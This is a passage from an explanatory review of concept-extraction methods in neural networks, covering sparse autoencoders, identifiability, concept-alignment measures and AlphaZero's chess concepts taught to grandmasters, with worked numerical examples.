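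### The completeness score

These tests deal with one concept at a time. Yeh and colleagues proposed a score for a whole set of concepts in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). To calculate it, a researcher discards everything in an activation except its scores on the chosen concepts. She trains a function to turn these scores back into an activation, feeds the result to the rest of the network and measures the accuracy. The completeness score is

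η = (accuracy with the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

If the network is 90% accurate, guessing gives 50% and the concepts alone give 80%, the score is 30/40 = 0.75.

The coin tosses from the first section show why the score is calculated for a set of concepts as a whole. Suppose the network reports whether the number of heads in three tosses is odd, and is always right. Someone who knows only two of the tosses is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, so any two of the three concepts score (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0. All three together score 1. Likewise, with 100 tosses, any 99 of the concepts together score 0.

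Credit should not depend on the order in which the researcher adds the concepts, so Yeh and colleagues average each concept's credit over every possible order. Each of the three tosses comes last in a third of the orders and gets all the credit in those, so its average share is a third. An intervention would also show that every toss matters, because changing any one of them always changes the answer.

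A high score shows that a set of concepts contains enough information to reproduce the network's accuracy, but the network may have used other information that is correlated with it. Sets that contain the same information also get the same score, so the score can't show which of them the network uses. For example, the activation (3, 1) has projections of 3 and 1 on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and projections of 2.6 and 1.8 on (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Either pair of projections is enough to recover the activation, so both pairs of directions score 1. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, 4,000 random directions would almost certainly score 1 too.

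### The rotation argument

This ambiguity affects extraction methods from the start, because no one specifies in advance which directions they should find. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the concepts.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument against identifiability in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They were writing about networks that try to learn separate, independent factors from unlabelled data. Suppose the two true factors are an object's size *s* and brightness *b*, which vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors,

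*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2.

The mixtures *u* and *v* are also independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A network that rotates them back before generating images produces exactly the same images equally often. We therefore can't tell from the images whether the factors are size and brightness or two mixtures of them, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle. Locatello and colleagues proved that equally good mixtures exist for every set of independent factors with a smooth distribution, if the method may use any function to turn factors into data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

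This doesn't make unsupervised discovery impossible, but it means that a method needs some assumption beyond independence to select one answer. SAEs assume sparsity.

### Red circles and blue squares

A method that favors sparsity can find concepts other than the ones the network uses. Suppose a network represents red and blue circles and squares with four activations, one each for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle is represented as (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue square as (0, 1, 0, 1).

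One dictionary has an atom for each property and rebuilds the red circle's activation as one unit of red, (1, 0, 0, 0), plus one unit of circle, (0, 0, 1, 0). Another has an atom for each combination of properties and rebuilds the same activation as 1.41 units of its "red circle" atom, (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). Both dictionaries have four atoms and rebuild all four kinds of object perfectly, but the second needs only one active atom per object instead of two. Its L1 penalty is also lower, at 1.41λ per object instead of 2λ, so training that rewards sparsity favors the combinations.

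The network may still handle colour and shape separately. Suppose its output says whether the object is red. It could simply copy the first number of the activation. It could also have one detector for red circles and one for red squares, and add them up:

max(0, *red* + *circle* − 1) + max(0, *red* + *square* − 1).

Both networks output 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones. One uses the concept "red" and the other uses two combinations, yet their activations at this layer are identical. A method that uses only these activations cannot tell the networks apart.

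Many interventions can't distinguish the two networks either. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the first dictionary adds (−1, 1, 0, 0) to the activation, and replacing "red circle" with "blue circle" in the second adds the same vector. This change turns the output from 1 to 0 in both networks. The networks do differ on the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), which is red without a shape. The first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. But no real object produces that activation, so this test brings back the problem of routes that the network doesn't normally use.

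Sparsity can also keep a general latent from activating when its concept is present. If tennis rackets nearly always appear with tennis, a single "tennis racket" latent can represent both, and the SAE uses one fewer active latent by leaving "tennis" off. Researchers call this absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports it in SAEs trained on images, along with a milder form in which the general latent weakens as the specific one gets stronger. An auditor who relied on the "tennis" latent would miss the examples with rackets.

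### Different sizes, seeds and designs

The number of latents partly determines which concepts an SAE returns. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and shape, but not one for each of the nine combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain their results in language models. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two SAEs for a Gemma model, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

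Researchers inserted latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already there, so the researchers used it to replace the overlapping latents instead. They found many latents of both kinds. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones had also changed existing concepts as well as adding new ones. Some of the larger SAEs' latents were finer versions of a single latent in a smaller SAE. Others resembled several at once, such as a "blue square" latent where the smaller SAE had separate latents for "blue" and "square".

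Leask and colleagues then trained small SAEs on the atoms of larger ones. The small SAEs split an atom for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that the Einstein atom is not a basic unit in the geometric sense. A language model may still need a unit for Einstein to recall facts about him, and the split can't show whether it has one. The researchers are unsure whether a single correct list of units exists, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes for each task.

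Even SAEs of the same size learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The rest could still represent real concepts, because if the layer contains a million, two SAEs could each find a different selection. But a researcher who has trained only one SAE can't tell which of its latents another run would have found.

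*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder's design also affects which concepts an SAE can find. In older SAEs that use only ReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the activation space. If small, medium and large objects lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction, a latent can be active for medium and large objects, or for small and medium ones, but not for medium ones alone. TopK SAEs instead assume that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. The second assumption fails if a model stores truth along one direction and the days of the week on a circle in two dimensions.

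Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on toy data and on real activations, and reported that an SAE missed the concepts that violated its assumptions. They also built a new SAE, SpaDE, which found concepts that the others missed. A concept's absence from one SAE's list is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### Known concepts and partly random SAEs

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model to compare with an SAE's latents, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts with artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true concepts and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four leading SAE designs the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

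When all the concepts were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the concepts. One of them, BatchTopK, had atoms that closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts. The researchers think TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for other solutions.

In real text some concepts are far more common than others, so the researchers also varied the frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is worrying for auditors, because the misbehaviour they are looking for may be rare.

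The second half of the study uses real activations, mainly from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs with some parts fixed at their random starting values or kept close to them. A "frozen decoder" has fixed atoms, and a "frozen encoder" has fixed directions for determining when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen decoder", the atoms can move, but each atom's cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

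The best partly random SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. In the editing test, researchers transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how well the edit changes one fact and how well it preserves the others.

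However, no single partly random SAE achieved all of these scores. For BatchTopK in the main layer, the results were:

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it preserves every other fact but fails to change the intended one. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to failure. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish it from an edit that changes nothing.

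The soft-frozen decoder did best at editing, but it is also the least random of the three. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, which is very high in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3. With this stricter limit, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the decoder kept most of its performance.

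The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across three layers of two models. "Match", the word used in the study's abstract, is therefore too strong as a general description. But the gaps are small enough to undermine the usual argument for SAEs. If a latent whose atom is mostly random can have a convincing description and support successful edits, then neither is evidence that training discovered one of the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

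### When only one dictionary fits

Supporters of extraction can reply that the ambiguity disappears under the right conditions. Squires and Ravikumar propose a general way to find such conditions. They separate assumptions about how concepts are distributed from assumptions about how concepts produce activations, then ask which changes to the concepts would satisfy both sets. If only trivial changes such as reordering would, the concepts are identifiable.

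Size and brightness fail this test because they still satisfy the assumptions after a rotation. But if each factor is equally likely to be 1 or −1, rotating the two by 45 degrees gives the pairs (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). One new factor is always zero when the other is nonzero, so the rotation breaks the assumption that the factors are independent. A classic theorem generalises this to any independent factors, as long as at most one follows a bell curve and the activations are weighted sums of the factors. The theorem doesn't allow more concepts than dimensions, so it doesn't apply to superposition.

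A second classic result can. It depends on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The small dictionary in the example of an SAE had the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). No two of these are multiples of each other, but the third is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so the spark is 3. If every activation uses at most *s* atoms, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its atoms when

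spark > 2*s*.

Part of the reason is that if two different codes with at most *s* atoms each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2*s* atoms. With one active atom, the small dictionary meets the condition, since 3 > 2. With two active atoms it doesn't, and (3, 4) can be written either as 5 units of the third atom or as 3 units of the first plus 4 of the second.

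The result also assumes that any combination of up to *s* concepts can occur, in freely varying amounts. The coloured shapes break this assumption because every object has exactly one unit of colour and one of shape. If some objects were a stronger red, with activations such as (2, 0, 1, 0), no mixture of the combination atoms could reconstruct them, because each of those atoms contains as much colour as shape. Atoms for the separate properties would then fit the data better. An SAE therefore has a better chance of separating two concepts if their strengths vary independently in its training data.

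Squires and Ravikumar point out that ordinary SAEs don't guarantee a large enough spark, though one can check a dictionary after training. For an SAE with 64 active latents, the spark would have to exceed 128, and testing every set of 128 atoms among millions is impractical. A common shortcut is to check only the most similar pair of atoms, but here their cosine similarity would have to be below about 0.008, which few large dictionaries could satisfy.

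The theorem also applies only to the best answer, which training may not find. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, any 100 of the random directions are almost certainly independent, so the spark is 101, far above twice the roughly 20 active concepts. A dictionary that rebuilt each activation exactly from about 20 atoms would almost have to be the right one. Three of the four designs never came close to rebuilding the activations exactly, so their difficulty was in training rather than in the uniqueness of the answer.

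### More consistent dictionaries

Newer work tries to improve training. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame part of the inconsistency on the encoder, which calculates all the codes in a single step and often gets them slightly wrong. Training then adjusts the atoms to fit the wrong codes. When the researchers fixed the atoms of a trained ReLU SAE and searched for better codes, the average correlation with the true codes rose from 0.83 to 0.98 on one set of artificial data. The search hardly helped when the atoms were wrong.

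ConSDL has no encoder. It searches for the best sparse codes for each activation separately, then updates the atoms. It also corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes and penalises atoms that are active together and nearly identical. In 16 artificial settings, some with many rare concepts, it recovered almost all the true atoms and codes.

On real activations, the only available measure was agreement between runs with different seeds. Across two image models and two language models, ConSDL's atoms were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE designs, and its codes were 35.9% more consistent. The gains over the strongest competitor on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%. The models were all small, and the method takes more compute to train.

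Choi and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove that a method has found the true concepts. On artificial data, consistency correlated closely with recovery of the true concepts, at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. But PCA gives essentially the same answer every time, and people found its concepts the hardest to recognise. Without the penalty on similar atoms, ConSDL was slightly more consistent, but its dictionaries contained thousands of near-duplicates. On the coloured shapes, ConSDL's L1 penalty would favour the combinations in every run, whatever the network did with them.

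Its concepts still depend on the size of the dictionary. In an image model, a small dictionary's single atom for golden retrievers corresponded to six atoms in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. The extra detail may be real, but agreement between seeds can't show whether the network uses "golden retriever" or the six features.

### Testing use where the mechanism is known

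To settle the dispute, researchers need networks in which they know the mechanism as well as the concepts in the activations. They could build both versions of the red detector, one that uses colour and one that uses combinations, and run every extraction method on each. A method that uses only the activations must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. A method that also uses the network's later layers might get both right.

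More realistic versions of the experiment are possible because researchers can already compile short programs into small language networks. They could choose which properties the program uses and let others, such as "evening", pass through without affecting the output. They could then compare how well probes with removal tests and SAEs with steering separate the used concepts from the unused ones. The experiment should include partly random SAEs and several seeds to show how much of a good score depends on training and how much on luck.

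A method that succeeds on small compiled networks might not work on a large model that has learned its own mechanism. For such a model, the best available test is probably whether researchers can predict the effects of intervening on a latent. Before each intervention, they would write down which answers should change, on which inputs, and which should stay the same. If fully trained SAEs led to clearly better predictions than partly random ones, that would be evidence that they had found something the model uses. If directions from labelled examples led to equally good predictions, there would be no particular reason to think that the SAE divides the activations the way the model does.

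## Why the gap between human and machine concepts is hard to measure

Researchers disagree about how far human concepts differ from machine concepts, and have no agreed way to measure the difference. A measurement would need a record of each set of concepts and a rule for deciding when a concept in one matches a concept in the other. But researchers can only infer people's concepts from their labels and judgements, and a network's concepts from a method such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder. They also have to choose the matching rule, since a human concept might correspond to one direction in a network or to a combination of twenty.

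### Whose concepts count as human

There is no single set H of human concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to her patient. A colour-blind person can't make some distinctions that most people make easily. Even people with the same vocabulary apply it differently. For example, participants in Ghorbani and colleagues' study often disagreed about what to call a cluster of images.

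The people who label a dataset are rarely the ones who will read the explanation. Marconato and colleagues warn that a label from an existing dataset may have a familiar name but mean something different from what the reader assumes.

A measured gap between a network's concept and people's concept means little unless we also know how much people differ from one another. Suppose a probe for "severe" agrees with an eye doctor on 85% of new scans, and a second doctor agrees with the first on 84% of the same scans. By this measure, the network is as close to the first doctor as the second doctor is. A network trained on labels from many doctors might even be closer to each of them than they are to one another, because training averages out their individual habits.

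### Judgements of similarity

Researchers can compare people with a network without labels or an extraction method. They show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. For the network, they find the two pictures with the most similar activations and count the third as the odd one out. The share of triplets for which both choices match measures how similarly people and the network group the pictures. This measure can reflect distinctions that people make but have no words for.

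Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for snow and one for animals. A husky on grass has the activation (0, 2), a wolf in snow (3, 2) and a snow plough at work (3, 0). Most people would pick the snow plough as the odd one out. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives a similarity of 4 for the husky and the wolf, 9 for the wolf and the plough, and 0 for the husky and the plough. By this measure, the wolf and the plough are the most similar pair and the husky is the odd one out, which looks like a clear difference between human and machine.

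But an engineer could triple the second neuron's activation and have the next layer divide it by three, which would leave the network's answers unchanged. The activations would now be (0, 6), (3, 6) and (3, 0), the husky and the wolf would score 36, and the snow plough would become the odd one out. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in how closely their measured concepts match people's.

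The comparison also gives one score for a whole layer, so it doesn't show which concepts differ. Rotating the activation space leaves all these dot products unchanged, so even perfect agreement would not show that the network has a separate direction for snow.

### One name for two concepts

A latent called "snow" may not match what people mean by snow. Marconato and colleagues make this precise by treating how a person names machine concepts as a game. She has a knob for each of her own concepts, such as the colour and the shape of an object in a picture. She turns one knob at a time and watches the numbers in the machine's representation. If turning the "colour" knob changes a number in a way she can follow, she names that number "colour".

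In their definition, a machine's concepts are aligned with a person's if each machine concept *M*ⱼ can be written as

*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*G*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ),

where *G*ᵢ is the one human concept paired with *M*ⱼ, *N*ⱼ is independent random noise and μⱼ is a function that meets two conditions. As long as *G*ᵢ stays fixed, *M*ⱼ must not change, even when someone forcibly changes the other properties of the input. And as *G*ᵢ increases, the average value of *M*ⱼ must either always rise or always fall. Each human concept in the comparison also needs at least one machine counterpart. It may have several, as when a network stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

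Let *s* be the amount of snow in a photograph, from 0 to 1, and *b* its brightness. A latent equal to *s*² is aligned with snow. A latent equal to *s* + 0.5*b* fails the first condition because it also changes with brightness. A latent equal to the distance between *s* and 0.5 depends only on snow, but it fails the second condition because it equals 0.5 both for a photograph with no snow and for one that is all snow, so its value doesn't distinguish the two.

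The usual check against labels can easily miss the first kind of failure. If snow (*s*) and brightness (*b*) have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 in the test photographs, the latent *s* + 0.5*b* has a correlation of 0.99 with snow. An engineer would name this latent "snow" with some confidence, even though it also responds to white sand.

To notice the problem beforehand, she would have to change the brightness of a scene without changing the snow, which is possible with photographs. Regulators need concepts like harmfulness, and it is much harder to change whether a request is harmful while keeping everything else about it the same. Some properties also depend on each other. People know that heating metal changes its colour, so Marconato and colleagues require the machine's counterpart of colour to change too when someone changes the temperature.

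A match may also hold only on familiar inputs. In an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, a concept extractor learned the shape and size of a small object that was always in the centre of the picture. When the object later appeared near the corners, a classifier could tell from the "shape" and "size" scores which corner it was closer to. This is concept leakage, which Marconato and colleagues prove can't happen when concepts are aligned. The extractor had full labels for both concepts, so labels alone don't guarantee alignment.

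Human and machine concepts sometimes match only as groups. A person may describe an object's position by how far right and how far up it is, while a network uses its distance and angle from the centre. Neither of the network's numbers matches either of the person's, but the two pairs hold the same information. Marconato and colleagues accept such mixtures within a group if people can follow the conversion. A network that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would not meet this condition, because the two are unrelated. Whether people can follow a conversion is a psychological question that requires user studies, which calculations on the activations cannot replace.

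The definition applies to human concepts and their counterparts. It gives a strict test of whether something belongs in the overlap between H and M, but no way to measure how far a machine concept without a counterpart is from anything people know.

### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues compare a whole dictionary of extracted concepts with a whole list of labelled ones. Their starting point is that SAEs and concept bottleneck models both learn a list of directions and use them in amounts that are never negative. All the vectors one can build this way form what they call a concept cone. If the rows of the dictionary *D* are the atoms *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the cone is the set of vectors

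*v* = α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + …, with every α ≥ 0.

For the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are zero or more. It contains (0.6, 0.8), although neither atom points that way. A labelled concept with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would therefore match no single atom in the dictionary, but a combination of the two atoms would match it exactly.

Rocchi and colleagues measure these kinds of match separately. For coverage, they take the direction *v* of each labelled concept in a bottleneck model and look for the amounts α that minimise

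‖*v* − (α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …).

The second term favours combinations that use few atoms. Coverage is the total squared length of the best combinations, divided by the total squared length of the labelled directions. It is close to 1 if the SAE's cone contains nearly all the labelled concepts.

One measure of alignment matches each SAE atom to the labelled direction with the highest correlation, ignoring its sign, and averages these correlations over the atoms. It does the same with the latents' activations and the labelled concepts' scores across a set of images, because two similar directions may still respond to different images. The overall figure is the mean of the two averages.

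The third measure, *R*², ignores directions. Rocchi and colleagues fit a linear formula that predicts the labelled concepts' scores from the SAE's latents, then calculate

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from each concept's mean score).

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the mean. A high value may depend on hundreds of latents for each concept.

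To see whether the measures could tell a good dictionary from a useless one, the researchers compared trained SAEs with untrained ones that had random weights. These are the results for DINOv2, an image network, on the photograph collection ImageNet:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Alignment | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| *R*² | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Judged by coverage, training moved the SAE away from human concepts. Judged by the other two, it moved the SAE towards them.

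Rocchi and colleagues attribute the random SAE's coverage to its lack of structure. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, every vector in the plane lies between two of them, so their cone contains every possible concept, human or not. Most of these tests use dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions. If the atoms are random, the cone of such a dictionary has an even chance of containing the whole space, whatever the number of dimensions, so high coverage may mean only that the cone excludes nothing.

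The trained SAE's coverage of 0.01 is stranger, because its latents predict the labelled scores so well. Part of the reason may be that a bottleneck uses its directions to read concepts from an activation, while an SAE uses its atoms to rebuild the activation. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activation for each unit of snow and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of pointed ears, and an SAE has learned exactly these two atoms. To read the snow without interference from the ears, a bottleneck needs a direction like (1, −0.75), whose dot product with the ears atom is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. That direction lies outside the SAE's cone, because building it would require a negative multiple of the ears atom. Even without the penalty, the direction's coverage is only 1/1.5625 = 0.64, although the SAE's latents give the exact amount of snow and *R*² would be 1.

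Alignment has a different weakness. It is an average over the SAE's atoms, so every extracted concept without a label lowers it. Suppose an SAE has 200 atoms, of which 100 match labelled concepts perfectly and 100 have a correlation of 0.1 with the nearest labelled concept. Its alignment is 0.55. If the SAE finds another 800 real concepts that nobody has labelled, also with correlations of 0.1, its alignment drops to 0.19, though all 100 perfect matches remain.

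*R*² gave the most sensible results of the three on ImageNet, but much less sensible ones on photographs of birds, where a random SAE scored 0.85 and a trained one 0.96 with an older image network. Random latents can preserve most of the information in an activation, and the linear formula recovers the labelled concepts from them.

The choice of SAE also strongly affects the measurement. For DINOv2 on the bird photographs, a standard SAE had a coverage of 0.75 and an *R*² of 0.94, while a TopK SAE had a coverage of 0.14 and an *R*² of 0.86. The network, the photographs and the list of human concepts were the same, so the difference in coverage comes from the SAEs, not from how the network's concepts relate to people's. Allowing more active latents in the TopK SAE raised coverage and *R*² but lowered the alignment of the atoms.

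Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend interpreting several together. They also call the labelled concepts only a "partial reference". The labels reflect somebody's choice of vocabulary, with its biases and omissions, and a good SAE should also find many unlabelled concepts. A dictionary is more plausible if a few of its atoms can rebuild the concepts everyone expects, but there is reason to doubt the whole dictionary if none of its atoms resemble anything familiar.

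This is a reasonable way to choose between SAEs, but it can't measure how many machine concepts lie outside H. An atom far from every label might be a machine-only concept, a human concept that nobody labelled, or noise.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to find machine-only concepts and check them with people. Human knowledge of the game is unusually well recorded, and players' strength is easy to measure. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. They looked for concepts that people already had, so they could not have found any that only AlphaZero had.

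Schut, Tomašev and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. The journal version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be represented as a direction in activation space and taught to someone else. To look for concepts, the team started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so an idea that distinguished them was likely to be advanced.

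AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. Schut and colleagues took the line of play it preferred from a position and compared it with a line it had considered and rejected. If the program follows a plan, they reasoned, some concept should be more present all along the chosen line. They therefore looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

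*v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation after *t* moves of the rejected one. In practice the left side has to be larger by some margin, since a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 3) along the chosen line, and (2, 1.5) and (2, 2) along the rejected one. With a margin of 1, the smallest vector that works is (1, 0), which gives scores of 3 and 4 for the chosen line and 2 and 2 for the rejected one. The second number in each pair doesn't help, because the chosen line starts lower on it than the rejected line but ends higher.

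For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, so that each vector had to satisfy more conditions and was less likely to mix several ideas.

The method needs no concept labels, but many of the vectors it produces represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore first filtered the vectors by whether the concepts could be taught to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from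 AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. For the concepts they show, training on the concept's examples helped much more. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number *k* of directions from either set:

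novelty = (error with *k* directions from human games) − (error with *k* directions from AlphaZero's games).

If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), then the squared error is 0.64 for the human direction and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, and the novelty is the difference, 0.28. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 vectors would have passed both filters.

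### What rank and novelty measure

Before they searched for concepts, Schut and colleagues looked for layers where AlphaZero's games contained something that human games did not. They took 17,184 positions from each source and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. They treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts and take the difference as evidence that machine-only concepts exist.

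The activations from AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher than those from human games, which is weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts humans lack. Rank counts every direction equally, whether the activations vary a lot along it or hardly at all. The higher rank also doesn't show that AlphaZero's games contain everything in the human games and more, since each set may have directions that the other lacks.

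AlphaZero's games might also just contain more varied positions. The researchers considered this and found that the raw board inputs had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, but similar input ranks don't rule it out. Suppose two inputs record whether there is a rook on one square and a bishop on another, and human games contain each piece alone but never both together. The inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a rank of 2. Adding positions with both pieces, (1, 1), leaves the rank at 2. But if a later layer copies the two inputs and has a third neuron that is active only when both pieces are present, adding those positions raises that layer's rank from 2 to 3, whether or not there is a new idea behind the combination.

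Both measures also describe what happens in human games, which isn't the same as what people know. All the activations come from AlphaZero's network, so if a grandmaster stumbles into a position he doesn't understand, its activation still counts as human. A trap that every strong player knows and avoids is missing from the games, although it is part of H. The concept vectors also come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from its games may reconstruct them better for that reason alone. The novelty filter is useful for finding candidate concepts, but only people can show whether they already know them.

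### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on four players who were current or former world champions in some category. Each player first tried to find the best move in puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

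| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One concept is to provoke a weakness and exploit it much later. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, and moves it to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn. This apparently pointless detour leaves Black's king less well protected. White can later give up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at 6 together, and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two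 of four afterwards, and called a move in another of them useful but "not natural".

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their counts. The total gain was 11 puzzles, with eight rises, three ties and two falls, so the standard error can't be much below 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the result is less certain than the reported figure implies. The 13 concepts also come from only four people.

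The more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they used training on random positions as a control. For the human study, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and taken the same final test. If that group had improved as much, the concepts would explain little of the improvement. But there are very few world champions to recruit, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

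The comments suggest that the players found something new in the moves, but they don't show whether the players learned the concepts in the form that AlphaZero has them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what their two main example puzzles have in common. A player could score better by learning something related but different, such as being more willing to give up the queen.

### Describing a concept without a word

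Describing concepts in words may make the set of machine-only concepts look smaller than it is. Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts because its words already refer to them. If a researcher counts a latent as human whenever someone can describe it, nearly all latents will eventually count as human, because a language model can help describe them. If she counts only latents with a short, accurate name, she will classify many familiar concepts as machine-only because nobody has named them yet.

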